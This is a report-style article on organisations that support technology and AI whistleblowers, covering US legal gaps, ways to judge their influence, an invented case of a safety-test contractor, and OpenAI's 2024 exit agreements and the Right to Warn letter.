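# Whistleblower support organisations and their influence on technology companies and regulation

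## Who supports technology whistleblowers, and how to tell whether they change anything

A whistleblower is a person with inside access to an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. They may report internally, to someone such as a manager, a compliance office or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Whistleblower support organisations give whistleblowers legal, financial, technical or practical help, and many also campaign for stronger protection. Several work largely with employees of technology companies, and since 2024 a few have concentrated on artificial intelligence.

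American law has no single definition of "whistleblower". According to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, each federal agency has its own definition, and the statutes differ on which industries, information and recipients they cover. The Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group unconnected with GAO, uses a broad definition that includes people who disclose evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, wasted funds, abuse of power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, safety or the environment. The last category matters most for AI, which can pose grave dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

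A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, whether by dismissal, demotion, isolation, or loss of pay or shares.

### Why insiders matter

The people who build an AI system usually learn of its faults before any official does. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often nobody else has the expertise to recognise a given model's risks. Governments can also learn of faults through measures such as safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration and incident reports, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the United States required almost none of these.

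They also expect insiders to remain useful after such rules are in place, and cite securities trading as an example. The field is old and heavily regulated, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. According to GAO, the SEC pays only for original information that leads to sanctions above $1 million, so the total is good evidence that insiders know things inspectors miss. The comparison to AI is imperfect because the SEC can fine companies and reward informants, and no federal agency has that role for AI safety.

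People who have information do not always disclose it. GAO interviewed specialists from six organisations that help people make disclosures or advise employers about them. Most said that fear of retaliation keeps employees quiet, and some also mentioned the cost of a lawyer. Broad confidentiality agreements deter people too, even where a court would probably refuse to enforce them, because employees who sign them seldom know that. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that very high salaries in the technology industry give employees more to lose by speaking out. Companies also divide information between teams, so one employee rarely sees the whole of a problem. An outside organisation could plausibly help with each of these obstacles, by explaining what a contract forbids, paying for a lawyer, or finding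 a colleague who has the missing information.

### The organisations

Seven organisations do much of the work of supporting technology whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is the only one that works only on AI. Karl Koch founded it as OAISIS in early 2024 and leads it with Maximilian Nebl. Both are former technology entrepreneurs. AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association founded in 2006. It mostly connects insiders who are unsure what they have seen with independent experts, and refers them to other groups for legal help.

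Psst works with technology and government employees. Its distinctive service is an encrypted online deposit box, which it opened in January 2025. Depositors can ask Psst's lawyers not to act until a second person raises a similar concern, which TIME described as an answer to the "first mover problem". According to Psst's *About Us*, two of its staff came from The Signals Network, so the newer groups have some ties to the older ones. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a New York non-profit that uses the courts and public advocacy to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded the group in 2024, and its legal defence fund gives grants to AI whistleblowers in the United States.

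The other four have wider remits. The Signals Network supports people who take information to journalists, and Whistleblower Aid is a non-profit law firm that opened in September 2017. AIWI estimates that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases concern technology. The Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center are decades older and deal with many kinds of misconduct in government and business.

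| Organisation | Founded | Base | Funding | Main service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | 2024, as OAISIS | Germany, through its host | Donations, mostly from one fund | Expert opinions and referrals for AI insiders |
| Psst | 2024 | Remote, in the US and Europe | A private technology foundation and individual donors | Encrypted deposit of concerns, matching, legal advice |
| LASST | 2024 | New York | Donations | Grants for legal costs, legal advice |
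| The Signals Network | 2017 | New York | Foundations and individual donors | Legal, psychological, security and housing help |
| Whistleblower Aid | 2017 | United States | Almost entirely contributions | Legal representation |
| Government Accountability Project | 1977 | Washington, DC | Several sources, none reaching half | Legal representation at reduced rates, advocacy |
| National Whistleblower Center | 1988 | Washington, DC | Donations | Help in finding a lawyer, campaigns for legislation |

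These organisations are small. The Government Accountability Project had revenue of $4.4 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Government Accountability Project*, a profile that draws on tax filings. Whistleblower Aid's revenue fell from $3.7 million in 2022 to $1.4 million in 2024, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Values United* (the organisation's registered name). Whistleblower Aid spent $2.1 million in 2024 and ended the year owing about $517,000 more than it owned. The Signals Network planned on revenue of $856,000 for the year to June 2026, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026).

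AIWI is smaller still. *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of its host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, records about €265,000 in grants and donations for the project and about €160,000 in spending. About 85 per cent of the income came through a donor-advised fund at the National Philanthropic Trust, in which the charity holds the money and a donor recommends where it goes. The accounts do not name the donor.

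Funding affects the evidence about these groups as well as their capacity. All seven ask donors for support, and much of what is publicly known about their results comes from pages and reports they wrote partly for those donors. Even basic facts can be uncertain. In April 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed LASST's fund as inactive, while AIWI's guide describes it as open to applicants.

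Right to Warn, which often appears beside these names, was an open letter published in June 2024, not a standing organisation. Its 13 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies, asked for the freedom to raise concerns about the technology.

### The gap in the law

The signatories explained their request in a line that Bullock and Arnold quote: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Most American whistleblower law does have this focus. California's general whistleblower statute, which was the most important protection for people at the leading AI companies when Bullock and Arnold wrote, covers only reports of legal violations.

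They illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its rivals, and a routine internal test then shows that users who get round its safeguards can make it plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and it publicly misstates the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who quietly told a government agency might therefore have no remedy if the company fired them. By contrast, federal employees are protected when they report substantial and specific dangers, and railroad workers when they report hazardous conditions. California's SB 53 has since extended similar protection to a limited group of AI safety staff.

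AIWI is more hopeful in its guide for insiders, where it calls the belief that no law covers AI risks a common misconception. AIWI argues that a company might be liable under existing computer-crime laws if it knows how people misuse its model and fails to install reasonable safeguards, in which case a report about this would concern a legal violation. Large differences between what a company says publicly and what it knows internally might also interest the SEC. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what a court might accept, and the employee has to decide whether to speak long before any court rules. AIWI's position that protection may exist is close to Bullock and Arnold's view that it is doubtful, and an insider would need a lawyer in either case.

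Protection also depends on which agency receives the report. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal statutes. GAO found that none of them specifically protects people who typically report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the FTC has no power of its own to protect them. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it would be a natural place to report the misstated test results in Bullock and Arnold's example.

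The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* created a further gap for people who report only inside the company. Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior management about possible violations of securities law. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had not gone to the SEC. He also did not use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which would have required an administrative complaint within 180 days of the dismissal. Instead, he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers direct access to a federal court, a longer time limit and double back pay.

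Two lower courts sided with Somers, but the Supreme Court reversed them 9–0 on 21 February 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect a person who has not reported to the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", and the justices held that a statute's explicit definition must govern. Somers had pointed to another clause, which protects disclosures covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, including internal reports. The Court answered that the clause still had a use, since it protects an employee who reports both internally and to the SEC and faces retaliation for the internal report.

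Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that Sarbanes-Oxley still protects internal reporters after the ruling, but with weaker remedies. About 80 per cent of those who received SEC awards in 2016 had first raised the matter inside their company. Employees who do this have no Dodd-Frank protection until they also report to the SEC, and an employer who acts quickly can dismiss them before then. Both statutes concern securities law, so a warning that a model is dangerous qualifies only if someone can also frame it as, for example, a deception of investors.

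### Three routes of influence

Support organisations try to change this situation by advising insiders, by publicising cases and by pressing for rules.

Advisers help individuals decide whether to report, to whom, and in what order. Under *Digital Realty*, a lawyer may change an employee's legal position by advising them to write to the SEC as well as to a manager. The Signals Network also counts helping people decide to wait, or not to proceed at all, as part of its work, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of what advisers achieve.

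Publicity works by getting customers, investors, reporters and lawmakers to react. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, went public with concerns that its owner, Meta, had failed to protect users' data. According to Psst (2026), its co-founder Jennifer Gibson led the case. Publicity can force a company to answer, but it exposes the whistleblower, and most clients avoid it. Of the 79 people whom The Signals Network supported in 2025, 78 remained anonymous. The one public case concerned a sheriff's office in California and was unrelated to technology.

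Pressing for rules means trying to change a company's reporting policy, a statute or a court's interpretation of a statute, so that the change covers people the organisation never meets. The National Whistleblower Center is campaigning for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 that would protect reports of certain AI dangers even if no one has broken a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to lawmakers in support of the bill and cited the Right to Warn letter. Such efforts can fail, as when the National Whistleblower Center (2017) filed a brief supporting Somers in *Digital Realty* and every justice voted against him.

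### Activity, uptake and outcome

A support organisation's work is different from its effects. Activity is what the organisation does, such as advising people, filing briefs and signing letters. Uptake means that someone with power adopts a change, as when a company rewrites its policy or a legislature passes a bill. An outcome is a change in how people are treated or the dangers they face, which here means less retaliation, or a hazard that a company corrects because somebody reported it.

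Activity is the easiest measure to collect and fills most annual reports. The Government Accountability Project says it has helped over 8,000 whistleblowers since 1977. The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025) reports 556 requests for help in 2025, up from 151 the year before. The number of people the network supported rose from 40 to 79, but the share of requests that led to support fell from about a quarter to about a seventh. These figures indicate need and capacity, but they cannot show how the 79 people fared compared with those whose 477 requests did not lead to support.

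Uptake is easier to verify because policies and statutes are public, but it may not change practice. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) counts around 150 countries with some legal protection for whistleblowers and roughly 60 with dedicated, fairly comprehensive laws. It reports that many people who speak up still suffer retaliation, and that enforcement is now the main obstacle in some countries.

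Outcomes are the hardest to measure. According to GAO, OSHA recorded 891 results in favour of complainants in fiscal year 2023. All but 23 were settlements; in those 23, investigators found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. The figures cover every industry and do not show which complainants had help from a support organisation. A fall in complaints would not prove that retaliation had become rarer, because complaints also fall when employees stop reporting wrongdoing.

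An organisation's claim to have influenced a company or legislature can be checked against the timing and against other possible causes. The change has to come after the organisation's effort, preferably soon after, and the effort has to come before the company or legislature had settled on the change anyway. Whistleblower-Netzwerk reports that its talks with European Commission officials and its written submissions contributed to the creation of a contact point for AI whistleblowers at the Commission's AI Office. That may well be right, but according to the same report, the EU's whistleblowing directive would apply to certain breaches of the AI Act from mid-2026, which gave the Commission its own reason to open a channel. LASST says its work helped persuade OpenAI to abandon its original restructuring plan. Its coalition was lobbying the attorneys general of California and Delaware at the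 time, but Elon Musk was also suing over the restructuring, so OpenAI was under pressure from more than one source.

The last check is to ask what would have happened if the organisation had not acted. This is especially hard to judge for advice, because people who seek help differ from those who don't. Journalists, lawyers, former whistleblowers and other partners referred about three quarters of the whistleblowers whom The Signals Network supported in 2024. Many had therefore already told somebody, and some would probably have gone ahead without the organisation, though perhaps with worse legal advice and more harm to themselves.

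## What the organisations do for an insider

Ruth, an invented contractor, tests AI models for a company in California. She spent a month trying to get round one model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts. The company's published safety report puts the figure at 4 of 100. Somebody may have discounted 14 of her successes for a sound reason, such as a fault in the test software, or to make the model look safer. Ruth can't tell which, and she is afraid of losing the contract if she asks.

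*Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, by AIWI, describes a process in which an insider first puts a question to outside experts. If their answers are worrying, AIWI helps the person find a specialist lawyer, and then money for any costs. This order conflicts with AIWI's advice elsewhere that insiders see a lawyer before taking any action. For someone in Ruth's position, seeing the lawyer first is probably safer.

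### Legal advice and contracts

The main reason is attorney-client privilege, which generally keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court. Conversations with AIWI are not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings, so AIWI warns people in its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, not to describe the concern itself when asking it for a referral. A lawyer can also consult technical experts under privilege, according to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*. Ruth might therefore get an opinion on the details of her own case, which no other route would give her.

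Psst, LASST and The Signals Network all provide free legal advice or help in finding it, and all three allow an anonymous first consultation. AIWI reports that LASST's fund is open to contractors and anyone else with an insider's relationship to an AI company. The law may be less generous to contractors than the fund is. SB 53, for example, protects certain employees, so a contractor's lawyer would have to work out whether their client has any claim under it.

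The organisations ask for only a general outline of the situation in a first message, with no documents attached. Ruth should send it from her own device, using a new encrypted email account. LASST also asks people to leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality. These rules protect both Ruth and the lawyers, because an employer that cannot punish her for reporting may still be able to sue over copied files.

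Her lawyer would then read what she has signed. If Ruth works through an agency, she may have one contract with the agency and another with the AI company. The lawyer would look for confidentiality terms and for a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company. For an employee, the lawyer would also check the terms on equity (shares or rights to shares), because a company may be able to cancel or withhold equity that a worker has already earned. Some agreements that seem to prevent a worker from reporting may break SEC rules, which can be a reason to report.

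It is unclear how many AI insiders get this advice in time. AIWI believes that most approach support organisations far too late, but gives no figure. It reviewed the cases of six named technology whistleblowers and could confirm legal support for only three. AIWI thinks this is an undercount because people do not always disclose having a lawyer. Six cases are too few to show whether those with lawyers fared better.

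### An expert opinion without confidential facts

AIWI connects insiders with experts through Third Opinion, a service that opened in December 2024. AIWI asks insiders not to disclose anything confidential. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process in full.

Ruth would open an online form through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, free software that newsrooms use to receive anonymous tips. AIWI does not store an email address for her, so she would receive a login code and have to keep checking for replies. Someone from AIWI would then speak with her on an anonymous call, camera off, to improve the question and discuss which experts to approach. AIWI asks what type of organisation she works for, so that it can choose experts with no ties to it, but does not ask for its name. Ruth can suggest experts and can refuse any whose identity she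 doesn't know.

The experts see Ruth's question only after they accept confidentiality terms. AIWI then relays their answers and her follow-up questions. This exchange can take several weeks, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. If Ruth is still concerned afterwards, AIWI can refer her to an organisation whose lawyers can hear the confidential part.

The wording of Ruth's question could reveal who she is. AIWI gives an imaginary example in which an employee called Tom first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" (Evals are tests of what a model can do.) After the call, this becomes several more general questions about what should decide whether a lab publishes evals, when it should withhold them, and what leading labs have done before. Without mentioning the model, the company or the numbers, Ruth might ask when a developer may leave successful attacks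 out of a published safeguard test, and what it should disclose about them. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify its source. It also recommends using a language model on one's own computer to remove any recognisable writing style.

Disguising the question limits the expert to a general answer. An expert could tell Ruth that developers often discount faulty test runs and should say so when they do, but not why this company changed its figure, since that depends on records she may not share. Third Opinion is therefore most useful to someone who knows the facts but not the professional standard, and Ruth is unsure of both. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right, and it forbids experts from advising anyone to break a contract.

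### Choosing where to report

If the answers leave Ruth more worried, she can raise the matter inside the company, contact a regulator, speak to a journalist, or wait.

The organisations differ on internal reporting. AIWI expects employees to raise most AI risks internally first, and it campaigns for companies to publish their policies on such reports. Psst advises people to consider avoiding human-resources hotlines, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Statistical studies have examined whether internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. Ruth's difficulty is more practical, because everyone who knows why the figure changed works at the company. A neutral question to the report's editors might explain the change within a day, or it might reveal that she is suspicious.

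Ruth could instead go to a regulator if the facts fall within its remit. In the United States, her lawyer might approach the SEC if the published figure could have misled investors. In Europe, the whistleblower channel at the Commission's AI Office, open since November 2025, accepts anonymous reports and has a dedicated team to process them, according to AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy*. That route would make sense if the company also sells the model in Europe. In either case, a lawyer can deal with the agency for her and withhold her name. AIWI says agency staff cannot guarantee anonymity in the same way.

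Recently, AI insiders who want to stay anonymous have usually gone to journalists. AIWI collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through the press. One of these cases shows the danger, because OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. Ruth would be easier to identify than most, because very few people know the original result of her test. Psst and The Signals Network can both advise her on dealing with the media, but they cannot increase the number of possible suspects.

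### Psst's safe and the problem of going first

In the first-mover problem, several people at a company share a concern and would each speak if a colleague did, but each waits for another to go first and none learns that the others are waiting. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who gave journalists more than 100,000 company records, has said he held back for many months hoping a colleague would step forward.

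Psst built an encrypted deposit box called the Safe. Only Psst's legal team can decrypt what a depositor writes. The depositor can ask for a lawyer immediately, ask for an introduction to a journalist, or leave the information until someone else from the same organisation deposits something similar. Psst based the Safe loosely on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool that matched college students' reports of sexual assault when they named the same perpetrator.

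Waiting for a match lets Ruth act only if somebody else comes forward too. If nobody does, the company need never learn of her deposit. A match may make the evidence stronger, because Ruth knows the original result and a colleague who edited the report might know who ordered the change. The company would also find it harder to dismiss their account as one person's grudge. Psst's Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that insiders now tend to know a smaller part of the whole story. She thinks this is partly because technology companies responded to Frances Haugen's leak of Facebook documents by restricting information and watching their staff more closely.

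The safe works only if enough people use it. Suppose that nine of Ruth's colleagues know about the altered figure, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure rises to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. Real colleagues do not decide independently, but the example shows why the safe's usefulness depends so much on publicity.

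In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, 55 of them through a test version of the safe. Gibson told GIJN that the system had matched at least one employee with a colleague who had similar concerns, and that Psst needed to make the feature better known. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away. So far, the safe seems to have worked mainly as a secure way to reach a lawyer. The evidence that it overcomes the first-mover problem is one match whose details Psst cannot disclose. Two matched colleagues can also share a misunderstanding, and a real hazard may get worse while a deposit waits for a match.

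### Money and care

If Ruth reports and the company ends her contract, she could face legal fees, which AIWI says usually run from $20,000 to $200,000 in a retaliation case. AIWI also says that whistleblowers' incomes average 7 to 10 per cent lower each year. A successful report to the SEC or one of a few other federal programmes can bring an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Ruth cannot count on an award, because most warnings about AI safety do not fall under any of these programmes.

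Three organisations offer grants that AI insiders can use. LASST covers only legal expenses, including technical consultants a lawyer needs for the case. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, but LASST prefers to reimburse expenses, which is awkward for someone who has just lost an income. Psst and The Signals Network can also help with living expenses, security, counselling and career changes. The Signals Network processes applications in one or two days, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, but applicants need a lawyer for the formal application, and the fund does not cover long-term living expenses.

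AIWI recommends approaching one organisation first, so that fewer people know about the case. That organisation can then bring in others. For instance, LASST might pay Ruth's lawyer while The Signals Network pays for counselling. AIWI is not one of the three grant-makers. Its German host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, changed its statutes to make it easier to give whistleblowers money directly, but it made no such payments in 2025 and was still looking for the funds. Its advisers are all volunteers.

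### What the organisations count

The published figures mostly record how many people asked for help. The table gives these figures for the organisations Ruth would be most likely to contact.

| Organisation | People or requests | Grants to whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| AIWI | No figure in its description of Third Opinion | None paid directly by its host in 2025 |
| Psst | About 100 requests in the first year | No total in AIWI's profile |
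| LASST | No figure in AIWI's profile | No total in AIWI's profile |
| The Signals Network | 556 requests and 79 people supported in 2025 | "Dozens" of recipients a year, no total in AIWI's profile |

The most important missing figures are those on the use of Third Opinion, because the platform is AIWI's distinctive service and had been open for a full year by the end of 2025. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's report for that year describes the platform, the hiring of two paid staff for AIWI, a security guide, and an early version of a tool to disguise writing style. It does not give the number of questions Third Opinion received or the number of experts who answered.

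The available caseloads are small compared with those of older services. According to AIWI, about a third of The Signals Network's roughly 40 cases in one year, or about 13, concerned technology. Protect, the leading British advice service, handles about 3,000 cases a year across all industries. A small caseload makes any success rate hard to calculate, but it is not a sign of failure in a field with few employers, where one informed person may matter a great deal.

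None of these figures covers outcomes, such as how many clients kept their jobs or how often a company dealt with the concern. AIWI describes Tom Devine, the Government Accountability Project's legal director, as "undefeated since 2006", but does not say how many cases this covers or how many ended in settlements. Lawyers can also choose which cases to take to a hearing.

In one of its public cases, Psst found an employment lawyer for Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security chief, so that he could sue Meta at no cost to himself. In another, it helped a Microsoft employee reach a journalist and expose the company's AI contracts with oil producers, which The Atlantic then reported. It would take evidence from the companies to show whether Meta's security or Microsoft's contracts changed as a result.

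AIWI's funding is better documented than its results. It depends mostly on money from the National Philanthropic Trust. According to *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Trust's grant for AIWI also made up nearly two thirds of all donations to Whistleblower-Netzwerk in 2025.

### AIWI's interviews and survey

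AIWI bases its case for these services largely on conversations with people in the industry. When it launched Third Opinion under its original name, OAISIS, it reported that a year of research had shown the lack of a trusted, neutral adviser to be a major obstacle. The announcement, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), includes an endorsement from William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, but does not explain how AIWI did the research.

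In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, AIWI wrote that interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies had shown that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One said that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI added that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and that it had a fairly good impression of the system at one company, which it did not name.

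The post does not state how many people AIWI interviewed, how it found them or which companies they worked for, so "many" could mean a handful. The unanimous support for publication calls for caution because people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, and may have had worse experiences. The bias could also run the other way if the most frightened employees refuse to talk to anyone. The quotations are good evidence that some insiders feel this way, but they do not show what share of the workforce does.

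AIWI has since designed a more formal survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, which would exclude a contractor like Ruth. The survey covers which concerns people know they can raise, what stops them from doing so, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey gives no sample size, response rate or findings on awareness or trust.

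The survey's anonymity makes it hard to know who has answered. AIWI says its recruitment methods, which it does not explain, will give some indication of who respondents are. It also includes questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer, and will remove contradictory responses. These checks should catch careless outsiders, though perhaps not former employees or people with friends at the companies. AIWI promises respondents "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. It ought to resolve that contradiction, since the survey relies on the trust of people who are wary of surveillance.

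Even a large, representative survey would measure only the need for support. If 70 per cent of staff did not trust their internal channel, that would be a good reason to offer another one, but it would not show that Third Opinion or a legal grant made anyone safer. AIWI could learn something about its effect by repeating the survey. It already uses social media advertisements to inform employees of large AI companies about their rights and how to report safely. If it showed the advertisements to staff at some companies before others, and awareness of these things rose first at those companies, the advertisements would be a plausible cause.

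### Funders, campaigns and confidentiality

Some insiders may suspect, with reason, that an adviser with a cause will steer them towards whatever helps that cause. AIWI advises individuals while lobbying their employers "both in public and behind closed doors", according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI. The National Philanthropic Trust's grant also combines the two roles. The lobbying register lists its purpose as advising and protecting insiders and shifting incentives towards safe AI. A dramatic disclosure could help shift those incentives while harming the person who makes it.

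Donors to AI safety work can also have strong views. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to grant-makers in the field, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the funds it describes. There is no evidence here that Tallinn funds any of the organisations Ruth might contact. But AIWI's largest grant comes from an unnamed donor, so she could not tell whether that donor's aims are similar to his or quite different.

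AIWI addresses this concern mostly through its rules. It takes no action without the insider's consent, its experts are independent, and the insider decides what to do with their opinions. AIWI also argues that it shares an interest with the companies in preventing false alarms. That shared interest may create the opposite pressure, because an organisation that wants companies to cooperate with its campaign might be too ready to reassure insiders. The consent rule does not remove this risk, since slanted advice can influence what the insider wants to do.

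A lawyer gives Ruth better protection, because a lawyer has a professional duty to the client rather than to a campaign. But the organisations choose which clients to take. Psst gives priority to AI and technology cases, and all three grant-makers can reject any application at their discretion. The organisations' aims are therefore more likely to affect who gets help than what a lawyer tells a client. If Ruth were in doubt, she could ask an organisation with different donors for a second opinion, but she would have to tell more people about her case.

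Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the help works. If an expert's answer satisfied Ruth that the company had corrected a faulty test, she would drop the matter, keep her contract and spare the company a false accusation, and AIWI would delete the conversation. Outsiders could not distinguish this good outcome from a case in which a careless expert talked her out of reporting a real danger.

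The organisations reply that clients would not come forward without secrecy. That is surely right, but they can keep clients' identities secret and still publish totals. The Signals Network publishes how many people ask for help and how many receive it, and Psst gave GIJN its first-year figures, both without naming people who wished to remain anonymous. AIWI could likewise publish how many questions reached an expert and how long the answers took. If a total is so small that it might expose someone, AIWI could report a range or combine two years' figures.

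Results are harder to collect, but an organisation could ask consenting clients a year later whether they had suffered retaliation, and an outside researcher bound by confidentiality could check a sample of the files. Third Opinion's 21-day deletion rule prevents most such follow-up, so AIWI would have to ask users for a brief anonymous rating before their conversation is deleted. Ruth could then at least learn how many earlier users had found the answers helpful before she decided to send a question.

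## The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

Public cases are easier for outsiders to check than confidential advice, because the people involved make dated statements. The best documented case in AI began in April 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. By late May the company had dropped that promise from its standard paperwork. On 4 June a group of insiders that Kokotajlo helped to organise published the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI had therefore made its main concession before the letter appeared.

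### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Equity vests on a schedule, and employees normally assume that once it has vested, it is theirs to keep. Because OpenAI was private, staff could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer.

Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May 2024, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

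Five days later Vox published the documents themselves. A separation letter told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said he could not take part in future tender offers. For someone with no other way to sell, the result would be much the same.

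The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI even wider powers. It could reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who could join a tender offer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the papers on 10 April 2023.

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The threat of losing it could still keep former employees quiet, and the secrecy clause made this effect hard to detect, because outsiders could not tell whether someone had no complaints or was bound not to voice them. The agreement's legal force was doubtful. According to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024), the US labour board had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though not for supervisors.

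The clause affected some people more than others. Beth Barnes, who signed it and later led research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, Barnes wrote that confidentiality agreements and AI companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators discouraged criticism more than the clause did. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought some people might have signed without noticing the clause.

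### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly working on forecasting. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study based on public sources, he announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024 and said he thought the company was neglecting safety to develop models faster. He first mentioned the exit agreement on 11 May, in a comment saying he had refused to sign it. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

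He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

In the following week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, both resigned. Their departures made people ask why former staff said so little, and Piper gave a reason in her first article. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, according to an interview with Piper that AIWI cites. A spokesperson told Piper that the company would not cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign. People close to OpenAI told her they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised on X and said he had not known about the provision.

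Documents that Vox published on 22 May made Altman's account of how much he knew harder to believe, because his signature was on the incorporation papers and other executives had signed the exit documents. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI made a much larger concession on the day the documents appeared. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. In a memo on 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024).

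### How many people OpenAI bound and released

AIWI says that the agreements bound more than 500 people and that only five have been publicly confirmed as released. Both figures come from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that Adam Scholl co-wrote. It concludes from an incomplete list of former staff that over 500 people "may have signed". By about the start of June 2024, five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

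When AIWI announced its case studies in 2026, it dropped the "may" and wrote that OpenAI's practices had bound over 500 people for life. The original count cannot support that claim. Several names were removed after people on the list explained that they had never signed, and the list was also incomplete, so the true number could be higher or lower. The threat to equity applied only to some of those who did sign. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dated that provision to 2019, and a person who worked there in 2017 recalled having no equity to lose.

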